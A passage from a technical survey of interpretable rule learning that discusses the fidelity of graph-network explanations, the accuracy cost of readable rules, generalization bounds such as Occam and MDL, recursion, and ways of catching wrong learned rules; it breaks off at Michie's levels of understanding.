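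Networks could also score well on tests without having any sound rules. The averaging networks reached 100% accuracy on one dataset built entirely from known rules, but on average they had fewer than one sound rule each among the kinds that Morris and Horrocks checked.

### Testing the explanation that people see

All these results compare a model with rules in a formal language. Many explanations of graph networks end in pictures, which may not match the rules behind them. Geng and colleagues found this problem in GraphTrail, a method that explains how networks classify molecules. GraphTrail builds rules from abstract concepts, measures fidelity with those concepts, and only then draws a piece of a molecule to represent each concept for the user. Some of the drawings are chemically impossible, such as a ring that includes hydrogen, which can form only one bond. On a dataset about which molecules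 can pass from the blood into the brain, none of GraphTrail's drawings matched a valid fragment.

Geng and colleagues therefore propose applying the final explanation literally. If a rule refers to a drawn fragment, a program searches each test molecule for exactly that fragment. The explanation is counted as right for a molecule only if the rule for one class applies, the rules for all other classes do not, and the network chose the same class. The classes are then weighted as described above. GraphTrail scored exactly 50.00% on the blood–brain data in all three runs, as an empty set of rules would, because fragments that match nothing are automatically counted as right for every molecule in one of the two classes.

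Their own method, LogicXGNN, ties its predicates to real molecules from the start. Each predicate combines the shape of an atom's surroundings with a record of which important numbers in the network's last layer are high. Decision trees then find rules that reproduce the network's answers and translate the predicates back into visible features, such as the type of atom. The weighted fidelity scores were:

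| Dataset | LogicXGNN | GraphTrail | GLGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs | 82.7% | 79.8% | 31.1% |
| Blood–brain barrier | 85.3% | 50.0% | no rules |
| Mutagenicity | 81.4% | 65.9% | 39.0% |
| Anticancer activity | 73.8% | 60.0% | 9.6% |
| Film actors | 74.2% | 35.4% | 0.0% |

The comparison somewhat favours LogicXGNN, because its predicates can apply to fragments that nobody has drawn, as long as they satisfy the translated conditions, while the other methods need an exact match. Geng and colleagues also report the best result over several tree sizes. Even so, LogicXGNN's rules disagree with the network on 15% to 26% of the weighted test cases, so they are far from faithful in the formal sense.

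### Models that are rules from the start

If a system makes its predictions by running the learned rules, R and M are the same program, so R(D) = M(D) for every dataset D. Rules rounded from a soft network meet this condition only if they replace the network in making predictions.

Calling a system a "rule learner" doesn't establish which of these cases applies. The predictions of DRUM and Neural-LP depend partly on counts and sums that the printed rules leave out, although Sadeghian and colleagues called both systems fully interpretable on the grounds that their predictions rest only on learned rules. A user therefore has to find out which program computes the answer. This hardly matters for MMDRUM, because a user could delete the network, run the extracted rules, and get the same predictions.

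A displayed explanation can be unfaithful even when the rules behind it are faithful. For example, an xclingo tree for theft by snatching omits the condition that there is no proof of violence against the victim. Read literally as a rule, the tree would also cover a robbery in which the offender used force on both the object and the victim, so it would be unsound for the program whose decision it explains.

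## How much accuracy do readable rules cost?

If a system predicts by running its rules, the rules explain every prediction correctly, but a neural network trained on the same data might have predicted more accurately. Researchers disagree about how often the network would do better. In published comparisons, the loss in accuracy from using rules ranges from zero to more than 30 percentage points.

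### A necessary trade-off or a myth?

Many researchers assume that readable models are less accurate. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) quote a healthcare paper in which Rich Caruana and colleagues write that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility". When DARPA, a research agency of the US military, announced its programme on explainable AI, it included a chart in which the best-performing models are the hardest to explain.

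In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, and points out that the DARPA chart showing this trade-off isn't based on data and has no units on its axes. Rudin's claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past crimes, rather than the pixels of a photograph. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate.

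Rudin also argues that readable models help people improve their data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and discover false assumptions about them, which improved the predictions significantly. A standard benchmark cannot measure this benefit because its data are fixed. A black box trained on the corrected data would benefit too, but Rudin reports that the most accurate predictors the team found were small, readable models.

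The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the trade-off as arising when none of the accurate models is interpretable, which can be true for some problems but not others. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which random forests, which combine many decision trees, were the most accurate but beat the main readable model by less than five percentage points on average.

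### Why a restriction can help or hurt

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy treat interpretability as a restriction on the learner, without defining it. Let H be the set of all models the learner may choose from, and H_I the subset that people accept as readable. The learner picks the model with the fewest errors on the training examples. Since every model in H_I is also in H, restricting the learner to H_I can never reduce the number of training errors.

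But users care about errors on new data, and these have two parts:

error of the learned model = approximation error + estimation error.

The approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the set could achieve on new data. The estimation error is the extra error from having to choose a model on the basis of a limited sample. A restriction can only raise the approximation error or leave it unchanged, but it may lower the estimation error. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

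| Set of models | Approximation error | Total error with 100 examples | Total error with 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All networks | 5% | 5 + 10 = 15% | 5 + 0.5 = 5.5% |
| Short rules | 8% | 8 + 3 = 11% | 8 + 0.1 = 8.1% |

With 100 examples the rules are better by 4 points, and with 100,000 the network is better by 2.6.

A small set of models tends to have lower estimation error because it can fit fewer accidental patterns in the data. For example, the language bias for primary alcohols left 14,892 possible rule bodies. To fit every possible labelling of n molecules, a learner needs at least 2ⁿ rules. Since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, single rules of this kind can fit every labelling of at most 13 molecules. If one of them fits 200 molecules perfectly, that is unlikely to be luck. A large network may be able to fit any labels on 200 molecules, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that it has learned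 anything.

The VC dimension, d, of a set of models is the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and colleagues use a standard upper bound on the estimation error that is roughly proportional to √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples. Four times as many examples roughly halve the bound. The actual error can be far lower, because a set with a huge VC dimension may still behave well on the data that occur in practice. The theory shows that restricting the set of models can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, so the effect has to be measured by experiment.

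### Rules on medical records

Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, compared rules from FOLD-R++, the program that learned the 13 income rules, with four other methods on five small biomedical datasets. These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over ten random splits of the data:

| Task | FOLD-R++ rules | Neural network |
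|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 74.3 | 80.9 |
| Autism screening | 93.4 | 97.5 |
| Breast cancer | 94.4 | 93.6 |
| Location of proteins in *E. coli* | 95.2 | 92.5 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 62.0 | 95.3 |

The rules scored slightly higher on two tasks, scored 4 to 7 points lower on two others, and failed on kidney disease. Random forests scored 1 to 5 points higher than the rules on each of the first four tasks.

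The kidney result looks more like a failure of the method than a loss of accuracy caused by readability. The rules had an F1 score of 76%, close to what a program would get by declaring every patient ill. Wielinga and Heyninck multiplied all measurements by ten because their solver cannot handle decimals, and this may have erased small but important differences.

One hybrid uses the rules only when the other model's confidence is 0.6 or lower. On the protein task, it raised the accuracy of a weak support vector machine from 57.1% to 87.5%, but the rules alone scored 95.2%. On autism screening and breast cancer, it lowered the random forest's accuracy by about one percentage point. The hybrid also gives rule-based explanations only for the cases that the rules decide.

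*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* compared methods on 14 datasets, training each method on only a fifth of the data. RIPPER averaged 75.5%, while XGBoost, a widely used black box made of many decision trees, averaged 82.2%. More than half of this gap comes from a single hepatitis dataset, on which RIPPER scored 20.6% and XGBoost 79.4%. These two scores add up to 100%, as they would if RIPPER gave every patient the rarer answer and XGBoost gave every patient the more common one. Without that dataset, the averages are 79.7% and 82.5%. On a dataset about evaluating cars, RIPPER scored higher, 90.3% to 80.5%. Converting all measurements to yes-or-no features may have put XGBoost at a disadvantage.

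A poor result from one readable model is also weak evidence about the others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven interpretable methods on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking. Measurable properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best on it.

### What the average over all ChEBI classes leaves out

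Flügel and Mossakowski's HyDI combines learned rules with a graph neural network. The network handles all 983 broader classes. For each of the 825 most specific classes, called leaf classes, Popper learns up to three rules with different penalties for missed positives and false positives. Flügel and Mossakowski compare these rules with the network on a validation set of molecules set aside for this choice. Whichever has the highest F1 score handles the class, and a tie goes to the rule.

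They restrict rules to leaf classes partly because errors accumulate down the hierarchy. If each of ten successive classifiers accepts 95% of the molecules it should, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of those molecules (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten.

Rules replaced the network on 314 leaf classes. The macro F1 score, the plain average over all 1,808 classes, fell from 0.737 to 0.731, which Flügel and Mossakowski call a minimal loss. But the other 1,494 classes still use the network, so their scores could not change. The results for each group of classes are less reassuring:

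| Who predicts the class | Classes | F1 of the network | F1 of HyDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,494 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Rules, missed positives weighted three times | 260 | 0.698 | 0.680 |
| Rules, false positives weighted three times | 30 | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| Rules, equal weights | 24 | 0.674 | 0.481 |

The mean loss on the replaced classes is

(260 × 0.018 + 30 × 0.055 + 24 × 0.193) / 314 ≈ 0.035,

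or 3.5 points, almost six times the overall figure. The 24 classes in the last row make up 8% of the replaced classes and account for 42% of the loss.

A rule could replace the network only if it did at least as well on the validation set, but for some classes that set is too small for a reliable comparison. Some leaf classes have only 25 molecules in total, which leaves two or three for validation. If there are two, a rule with no false positives has an F1 score of 1 if it finds both and 0.67 if it finds only one. One molecule can therefore decide which model handles the class. Picking the best of up to four candidates on so little evidence favours those that scored well by chance, and that advantage doesn't carry over to the test set. Repeating the comparison on different parts of the data, or requiring a rule to win by a clear margin, would make the choice more reliable.

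Some of the classes are also hard to express as rules. Bioconjugates have no structural definition, so no correct rule about atoms and bonds exists for them. A diterpene is a terpene with 20 carbon atoms, but the learner cannot count atoms. It also lacks a predicate for the β arrangement of 6β-hydroxy steroids.

Other errors come from the network. If it fails to place a molecule in its broader class, such as the diazoles, HyDI misses the molecule even when the rule applies.

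The 3.5-point drop in accuracy also comes from using rules only in the most favourable cases. The network still handled the other 511 leaf classes, either because it did better on the validation set or because there was no rule to compare it with. Popper had 60 seconds per attempt and found no rule for 149 classes. Using rules for every leaf class would probably reduce accuracy further.

### Rules against regression in the 1990s

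In the 1990s, ILP competed well with other methods in chemistry. In *Theories for mutagenicity*, Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues (1996) used it to predict which of 230 nitroaromatic compounds are highly mutagenic, meaning that they readily cause genetic mutations. Earlier chemists had found that a regression formula worked well for 188 of the compounds but poorly for the other 42, so the experiments treated the two groups separately.

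The standard methods received four features. Two were general chemical properties: how readily the compound dissolves in fat rather than water, and the energy of one of its electron orbitals. Experts had devised the other two for these particular compounds. One indicated three or more fused rings, and the other flagged five compounds that were less active than expected for unknown reasons. Progol received the two general properties and a list of atoms and bonds instead of the experts' features. In a second run, it also received definitions of common structures such as benzene rings and nitro groups. The percentages of correct predictions were:

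| Method | 188 compounds | 42 compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 89 | 67 |
| Neural network | 89 | 69 |
| Decision tree | 88 | 83 |
| Progol with atoms and bonds | 82 | 83 |
| Progol with added definitions | 88 | 83 |
| Always choosing the more common class | 66 | 69 |

Srinivasan and colleagues set out to test whether ILP would do significantly better than feature-based methods on such data, but concluded only that it does comparably well. On the 42 difficult compounds, Progol correctly classified every compound that regression did, plus seven more. But the decision tree did as well as Progol on these compounds, and the sample is small.

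Progol's result is more impressive because it had no features designed for these compounds. Without the experts' two features, the standard methods' scores on the 188 compounds fell to 82–86%. On the other 42, Progol found a single rule that identified a new warning sign for mutagenicity, a double bond attached in a particular way to a five-membered aromatic ring. It also found a description that fits the five unexplained compounds, which belong to a group with low orbital energy and at least one five-membered ring.

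The neural network in these experiments was a small four-input network from the mid-1990s, so its score doesn't indicate how well a modern graph network would perform.

### Three sources of lost accuracy

When rules predict worse than a network, the cause may be the logic, the search or the vocabulary, and each needs a different remedy.

**The logic cannot express the right rule concisely, or at all.** Without counting, a rule that a molecule has at least 20 carbon atoms needs 20 variables and 190 inequalities to keep the atoms distinct. Flügel and Mossakowski allowed only six variables. A rule for exactly 20 also needs a way to exclude a 21st atom. Rules that combine many weak pieces of evidence have the same problem. If any five of ten symptoms put a patient at risk, rules without counting need 252 alternatives, one for each combination of five, while a simple score needs only ten equal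 weights and a threshold. The solution is to use a richer logic with counting and exceptions, such as answer set programming, or to leave classes that need such rules to the network. Forcing a network into a simpler logic can also reduce accuracy. When Morris and colleagues removed the negative weights from graph networks, the networks became less accurate on rules with exceptions.

**The right rule is expressible, but the learner does not find it.** Some of the 149 classes without a rule may belong here. Dziugaite and colleagues give a theoretical example, in which the learner must find a rule with three alternatives, such as

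(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f).

Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm can efficiently find a rule with three alternatives, such as "(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)", in general, even if a perfect rule of this form exists. But the same rule can also be written as eight statements that must all hold, beginning with "a or c or e" and "a or c or f". Learning becomes easy if every possible statement of this kind is treated as a feature. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are (2 × 20)³ = 64,000 such statements, counting negated features, and the learner only has to find a set of them that must all be true. The result can be just as accurate, but the list may be too long for most people to call readable. Requiring the more readable form therefore increases computing time, and reduces accuracy only if the time runs out.

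Billa and colleagues observed a similar "interpretability tax": methods that explicitly aim for small models took significantly longer to train. The remedies are more time, tighter limits on the search, and better pruning, such as Shrinker's removal of pointless rules. More time doesn't help once Popper has finished its search.

**The background knowledge lacks a predicate.** On the 188 compounds, Progol's accuracy rose from 82% to 88% with the added definitions. These contained no new measurements, since the list of atoms and bonds already included every benzene ring. But a six-membered ring has six bonds, and Progol's rules could contain at most four literals. The predicate `benzene` let a rule describe the ring with one literal. For the 6β steroids, the obvious remedy is a predicate for the β arrangement. Flügel and Mossakowski plan to add functional groups and ring structures, and to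 try predicate invention. Someone who knows the subject can often supply such predicates quickly.

The three causes overlap, because a new predicate can make up for a weak logic or a short search. A predicate for the number of carbon atoms would make diterpenes easy to classify without changing the logic. But a richer logic or a longer search can't always make up for a missing predicate. Neither can distinguish ethanol from dimethyl ether in a table of atom counts, for example. Searching longer with the wrong vocabulary can even do harm, because the learner may find a more complicated rule that fits the training examples by accident.

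### Letting several rule sets vote

Rules can also lose accuracy by fitting the training examples too closely. A common remedy in machine learning is to train several models and let them vote, which normally means repeating the training. Liu and Cropper (2025), in *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles*, avoid this by running Popper once and saving the hypotheses it finds along the way. Whenever Popper finds a hypothesis at least as good as the best so far, the program keeps it. Each one then receives the weight

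(training accuracy)² × e^(−0.0017 × MDL cost),

where the MDL cost is again size plus errors. The program divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1, and predicts "yes" if the hypotheses that say yes have a total weight of at least 0.5.

Suppose there are 200 training molecules and Popper saves three hypotheses, made up of rules with six literals each:

| Hypothesis | Rules | Literals | Errors | Training accuracy | MDL cost | Final weight |
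|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 40 | 80% | 46 | 0.28 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 24 | 88% | 36 | 0.34 |
| C | 3 | 18 | 14 | 93% | 32 | 0.38 |

Normally Popper would return only C. In the vote, A and B together can overrule it.

Liu and Cropper tested voting on 37 tasks, including drug design, games and visual puzzles, with three ways of scoring hypotheses. Voting significantly improved accuracy in 45 of the 111 combinations and reduced it in 3, with an average gain of about 4 points. Almost all of the gain comes from one score, which first minimises missed positives, then false positives, then hypothesis size. Popper overfits badly with this score, and voting added 11.8 points. Voting added 0.5 points with the MDL score and 0.2 with a score that puts the total number of errors first. Choosing a sensible score matters more than voting, since accuracy with the score that overfits still averaged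 only 71% after voting, compared with 85% for MDL.

Voting took less than 1% extra time. The usual alternative, training Popper three times on random samples of the examples, took three times as long and was no more accurate on average.

A weighted vote makes the explanation more complicated. If models A and B accept a molecule and model C rejects it, the full explanation consists of a proof from A, a proof from B, the failure of all three rules in C, and the weights. Flügel and Mossakowski decided against a weighted vote in HyDI because nobody could attribute the result to a single model.

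In principle, a vote can become an ordinary set of rules again. In the example, two of the three hypotheses make a majority, so the vote accepts a molecule exactly when A and B, A and C, or B and C accept it. Combining the rules within each pair in every possible way gives 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 11 rules. Each has a head and up to ten conditions, so the set has up to 121 literals, compared with 18 in C alone. These rules would be faithful to the vote, but few people would want to read them. Liu and Cropper mention a 2024 method by Yan and colleagues that merges an ensemble of relational decision trees into one shorter list of rules while retaining the ensemble's accuracy.

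## Do the rules hold for new cases?

The rule for primary alcohols classified all four training molecules correctly and then failed on methanediol, so a perfect score on the training data is, by itself, weak evidence that a rule will hold for new cases. The strength of that evidence depends on how many rules the learner could choose from, how many examples it had, and whether the new cases resemble the training examples.

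### How often a bad rule fits by luck

Sinha (2019) describes a classroom demonstration in *COS 511*, the lecture notes for a Princeton course on machine learning theory. Each of 95 students wrote down a sequence of 20 zeros and ones, and the lecturer then revealed a 20-digit sequence generated by coin flips. The student who did best on the first ten digits got 20% of them wrong, but got 40% of the other ten wrong. One student has about a 5% chance of guessing at least eight of ten digits correctly, but the chance that at least one of 95 does so is over 99%.

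An ILP system that considers a million rules has many more chances of a lucky fit. In an earlier year's notes for the same course, Feng (2018) derives a limit on this luck:

1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of all new cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε. It gets m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm).
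2. If the learner chooses from a set H of |H| rules, the probability that any bad rule in the set gets all m examples right is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
3. Set this probability equal to δ and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a rule from H with no training errors therefore satisfies

true error ≤ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With a million candidate rules, 200 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is (13.8 + 3.0) / 200 = 0.084. This means that, with 95% probability, the rule is wrong on at most 8.4% of new cases. Doubling the number of examples would halve the limit. Having a thousand times as many candidates would raise it only from 8.4% to 11.9%, because the formula uses the logarithm of their number.

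For the 14,892 typed rule bodies for primary alcohols, 200 examples give a limit of 6.3%. With only the four original molecules, the formula gives 315%, which is no limit. The formula is equally useless for a learner that may combine any number of rules, because the eight predicates about lists and numbers allowed at least 2 to the power of 3,183,545 hypotheses, and a limit of 8.4% would require more than 26 million examples.

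### What the guarantee assumes

The user has to fix the set of rules before seeing the examples. The formula has to include |H|, the size of that set, even though the learner ends up with only one rule. Leaving it out would lower the limit from 8.4% to 1.5%, but Feng explains that this would be a mistake. The learner picked the rule because it fits these examples, so its success on them can't be treated as the result of independent draws. The same applies when a user sees a search fail, adds a predicate and tries again. The set then has to include every rule the user would have been willing to try.

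This is a problem for ALBI, whose language models write rules without fixed restrictions on their form. A version of the formula in lecture notes from the University of Washington could apply. If the user chooses a language for writing rules in advance, at most 2ᵇ rules can be described in fewer than b bits, so b × ln 2 can replace ln |H|. Rules of fewer than 20 bits get the same limit of 8.4% with 200 examples. But a hundred characters of Prolog at eight bits each take 800 bits, which puts the limit far above 100%.

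The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same source as the training examples. Flügel and Mossakowski deliberately break this condition by choosing near misses as negatives. Their rule for pyrazoles may be reliable among diazoles, but the guarantee would not extend to pyridazine, which is not a diazole.

This version of the formula requires a rule with no training errors. The original Popper accepted only such rules, so it overfits mislabelled data, as Wahlig (2021) points out in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*. If the rule may make some training errors, the limit becomes the training error plus a margin. A standard formula for the margin is √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m), which gives 20.5 percentage points for a million rules and 200 examples. A rule with 5% training errors could therefore be wrong on up to 25.5% of new cases.

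### A small set of rules, not a short rule

The first formula does not include the length of the chosen rule, so within a given set, a rule with three literals and a rule with ten get the same limit if both fit all the examples. Short rules have an advantage only because there are fewer of them than long ones.

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, makes the point with an absurd learner. All possible rules are numbered in order, and the learner can use only those whose number is p to the power of pᵖ, where p is a prime no larger than the number of examples. Nearly all these rules are enormously long, since the rule's number already has 2,185 digits when p = 5. But with 200 examples there are only 46 of them. If one of them fit all 200 examples, the limit on its error would be 3.4%, lower than the limit for the million short rules.

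Such a fit is very unlikely, so a set of rules has to contain a good rule as well as be small. Cropper and Dumančić apply the same reasoning to ILP, arguing that if two sets both contain the right hypothesis, searching the smaller one leads to fewer errors. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that the theory justifies a preference for simple sets of hypotheses, but not for simple individual hypotheses. The justification is also relative to the set. The result should be close to the best in the set, which is of little use if the best is poor, so prior knowledge has to limit how far one simplifies.

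Philosophers still dispute whether even this supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Daniel Herrmann described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses in a set, and claims it works just as well. In a reply titled *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) observe that Herrmann's argument does not depend on complexity, since any restriction unrelated to simplicity would work.

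For an ILP user, this makes the choice of language bias especially important. A chemist who allows only a few relevant predicates gets a small set of candidate rules that probably contains a decent one. This restriction also tends to make the rules readable, but readability doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

### Is the smallest hypothesis the best one?

Many ILP systems nevertheless return the smallest hypothesis that fits. In *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, Hocquette and Cropper (2026) tested whether this helps. They extended Popper to minimise seven different cost functions and ran it on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including drug design, games, visual puzzles and string editing. There was no time limit, so Popper always found a hypothesis with the lowest possible cost. Earlier comparisons used systems that search imperfectly, which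 makes it hard to separate the effect of the cost function from that of the search.

| What Popper minimises | Domains (of 25) with the best or joint best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Errors, then size | 15 |
| Errors plus size (MDL) | 10 |
| False positives, then false negatives, then size | 8 |
| Errors only | 7 |
| False negatives, then false positives, then size | 5 |
| False positives, then false negatives | 4 |
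| False negatives, then false positives | 3 |

Each cost function gave higher accuracy more often with hypothesis size as a tie-breaker than without it, but most of these gains were small. Popper's average accuracy was 88% when it minimised errors only, 87% when it then minimised size, and 83% when it minimised description length (MDL). Preferring the smaller hypothesis lowered accuracy by 4 points on the Alzheimer's drug tasks and raised it by 1 point on the puzzle game Zendo. When Popper minimised false negatives first, the same preference lowered accuracy by 8 points on a collection of facts about sports and raised it by 3 points on string editing.

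Minimising hypothesis size had a statistically significant effect on artificial tasks but not on real-world ones. Hocquette and Cropper suggest that this is because people who invent a task usually base it on a simple rule, so a preference for small hypotheses suits these tasks. Real-world tasks need not have a simple rule behind them. In many domains, size made no difference because the extra conditions in the longer hypotheses were redundant. Removing those conditions still makes the rules easier to read.

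MDL did best with more than 100 positive examples and poorly with fewer than ten. It learned nothing on a satellite fault task with nine positive examples. The best rules for a university department task show why: they had five literals and covered five positives and two negatives. Compared with an empty hypothesis, they remove five errors but add two errors and five literals, which raises the MDL cost by 2, so the empty hypothesis is chosen. With fewer than 100 positives, minimising false negatives first worked better, and it produces broad rules. That advantage shrank as the number of positive examples grew, and cost functions that put false negatives first were among the least accurate on noisy data.

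### Measuring rules and errors in bits

MDL counts every literal as 1 and every error as 1, although some predicates are more specific than others and some errors more surprising. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* replaces these counts with probabilities. Imagine a sender who has to transmit the labelled examples to someone who already has the background knowledge. The sender first transmits a hypothesis h, then the examples E with its help. The best hypothesis makes the whole message shortest:

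cost = −log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(E given h).

The paper works through a small case with the numbers from 0 to 9. The positive examples are 2 and 5, the negative example is 3, and the candidate rule is `f(X) :- prime(X)`. The message has these parts:

- The predicate `prime` takes 2 bits, because 4 of the 16 background facts use it and −log₂(4/16) = 2. The more general predicate `even`, with 6 facts, would take only 1.4 bits.
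- Two numbers for how reliable the rule is take 6.5 bits.
- The number of examples that the rule covers takes 3.6 bits.
- The rule covers four numbers (2, 3, 5 and 7), and three of them are the examples. There are four ways to choose three out of four, so identifying them takes 2 bits.
- The labels take 3.4 bits, since the rule is right about two examples and wrong about one.

The total is 17.5 bits. Under MDL, the same rule scores 3, two for its literals and one for a false positive, while the empty hypothesis scores 2.

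MDL doesn't count the bits needed to pick out the examples from all the cases a rule covers, and counting them would penalise rules that cover too much. Suppose there are 20 positive examples, no negatives, and 1,000 possible cases. The hypothesis that everything is positive makes no errors and has one literal, so MDL favours it. Picking out 20 cases from 1,000 takes about 138 bits, whereas a rule that covers only 40 cases, including all 20 examples, needs 37. The narrower rule can therefore be about 100 bits longer and still give a shorter total description.

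For most of the tests, the researchers generated 10,000 random hypotheses per task, picked the best one according to each of the two cost functions, and compared the chosen hypotheses on new cases. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases.

- **Ordinary tasks.** On 30 standard datasets there was no significant difference from MDL.
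- **Noise.** There was also none when 10% to 50% of the examples received random labels, or on the naturally noisy Alzheimer's data.
- **Few examples.** Minimum message length did better at all eight training sizes from 1 to 500 examples. The gain was largest, 6.8 points on average, with a single example.
- **Unbalanced examples.** It was significantly better in 11 of 12 combinations of training size and share of positives.
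- **One kind of example only.** A more practical learner with an approximate version of the cost gained 9.2 points over MDL with only positive examples and 25.9 points with only negative ones.

Comparing random hypotheses isolates the effect, but it is not a realistic way to learn rules. The practical learner is not guaranteed to find the best hypothesis, and the user has to estimate in advance how reliable the rules will be. The researchers suspect their own estimate was too optimistic for the noisy tasks.

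### Why recursion can reach beyond the data

The guarantees described so far do not cover inputs larger than those in training, because larger inputs come from a different source than the training examples. Still, some learned programs are correct for inputs of any size, such as the recursive program that finds the last element of a list.

The program's first rule is correct for lists with one element. If the program is correct for lists with n elements, the second rule makes it correct for lists with n + 1, since removing the first element does not change the last one. By induction, the program is correct for every length. This argument uses the meaning of the rules and no statistics.

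*Turning 30* (2020) notes that without recursion, a system needs a separate rule for each list length. The recursive program has 7 literals. Separate rules for lists with one, two and three elements have 4, 5 and 6 literals, or 15 together, and they fail on lists with four elements. Popper's preference for small hypotheses would therefore lead it to choose recursion if the training lists had all three lengths. If they all had three elements, however, it would choose a rule that takes the third element, which needs only 4 literals because it doesn't check where the list ends. That rule would fail on every other length. Hocquette and Cropper found that minimising size helped on string editing, where programs are often recursive, by 1 to 3 points depending on the cost function.

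Cropper and Dumančić contrast ILP with neural networks that learn addition. In experiments they cite, networks trained on 10-digit numbers could still add 20-digit numbers, but their accuracy dropped drastically at 100 digits. An ILP system could learn the sorting algorithm quicksort from a few examples, and the program would sort lists of any length. However, the background knowledge in their example already includes predicates for splitting a list around a value and for joining two lists, which would help the system considerably.

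Tests of recursive learning do not always use larger inputs than those in training. Cropper and Morel trained Popper on ten positive and ten negative examples per list task and tested it on 2,000 others, but the training and test lists both had up to 50 elements. Evans and Grefenstette's system is a clearer case of generalizing to larger inputs. It learned rules for divisibility by three from the numbers 0 to 6, and anyone can verify that these rules hold for larger numbers.

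Recursion also magnifies mistakes. If a program handled each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would process only 37% of lists with 100 elements correctly. In *Pac-Learning Recursive Logic Programs*, Cohen (1995) doubted that a recursive program that is only approximately correct would often be useful.

### A wrong rule that passed every test

One of ALBI's 30 tasks was Andersen's points-to analysis, a method for working out which memory locations each variable in a computer program may refer to. The textbook solution has four rules. One of them deals with statements that store a value through a pointer, and with plain names it reads

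```
points_to(R, X) :- store(P, Q), points_to(P, R), points_to(Q, X).
```

If P may point to R and Q may point to X, then R may point to X after the program stores Q in the place that P points to.

Benterki and colleagues report that Popper could not distinguish this rule from alternatives that cover too much, because the task had no negative examples. Popper's solution relied on coincidences in the background facts and would fail on larger programs. Gemini produced all four textbook rules at the first attempt. It had presumably learned the method in training, in which case knowledge from outside the task's data made up for the missing negative examples.

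GPT 5.4 Pro also had a correct rule, but the final shortening step damaged it, and the result still passed every test. If the step removed `points_to(P, R)` from the rule above, for example, R could be anything, and a single store statement would make every location in the program point to X. Removing a condition only makes a rule more general, so the new rule would still cover every positive example that the old one covered, and only a negative example could reveal the mistake.

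A larger set of positive examples would not have helped. The guarantee would still cover only new cases from the same source, which are all positive, and a rule that accepts everything is never wrong on those.

### How to catch such rules

The most common check is to set some examples aside before learning. The rule is then chosen without using them, so the formula without |H| is valid. If a rule makes no errors on 100 of these examples, its true error is at most 3.0 / 100 = 3%, with 95% probability, however many candidates the learner considered. If the user compares several rules on those examples and keeps the best, the formula no longer holds, because that rule may have scored well by chance. Very small test sets are also no use. Some of HyDI's validation sets contain only two molecules, for which the formula gives a maximum error of 150%.

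Held-out examples have the same faults as the source they come from. In the pointer task, they would also all have been positive, so the damaged rule would have passed again. The activation rate used for trained agents has the same weakness, since it does not count false alarms. To find such faults, a user has to change the source, for instance by running the learned analysis on a larger program, sorting longer lists, or classifying molecules from another family. Benterki and colleagues ran a related check by replacing the predicate names with meaningless ones. A change that should not affect the result is a good test because nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. However, their version tests the learner and would not have exposed the shortened rule.

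A more direct way is to look for counterexamples. Because the rule is readable, a user can work out which cases it covers and check whether they belong. Popper's smallest rule for primary alcohols omits `carbon(X)`, so it wrongly covers hydroxylamine. Adding that molecule as a negative example forces Popper to restore the condition. One chosen counterexample can be more useful than hundreds of random molecules, few of which might have had two hydrogens on a nitrogen atom. Cropper and Dumančić describe the Robot Scientist, a system that automated this cycle. It used ILP to form hypotheses about yeast genes, designed and physically carried out experiments to test them, interpreted the results and started again. They credit it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge independently.

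Experts can also find mistakes without new data. They can see that a store rule must depend on where P points, just as a chemist can see that a rule for alcohols should mention carbon. Cropper and Dumančić quote a 1994 argument that a scientific theory must be "understandable and open to critical analysis". Expert review works best when the expert already knows roughly what the answer should be. It is less reliable for a rule that nobody has seen before, such as Progol's warning sign for mutagenicity. Such a rule may look odd because it is wrong or because it is new, and only further experiments can show which.

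A readable rule can still be false. If the system uses the damaged store rule to derive that some location may point to X, the proof is faithful because each step follows from the rules and facts that the system used. The conclusion may still be false for the program under analysis. The proof gives a place to start the repair because it identifies the rule that produced the error.

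## Do people understand the rules?

Experts can find the mistake in a learned rule only if they understand the rule, and readable notation does not guarantee that they will. Donald Michie's "ultra-strong" standard is the highest of three levels of machine learning that Michie distinguished in 1988:

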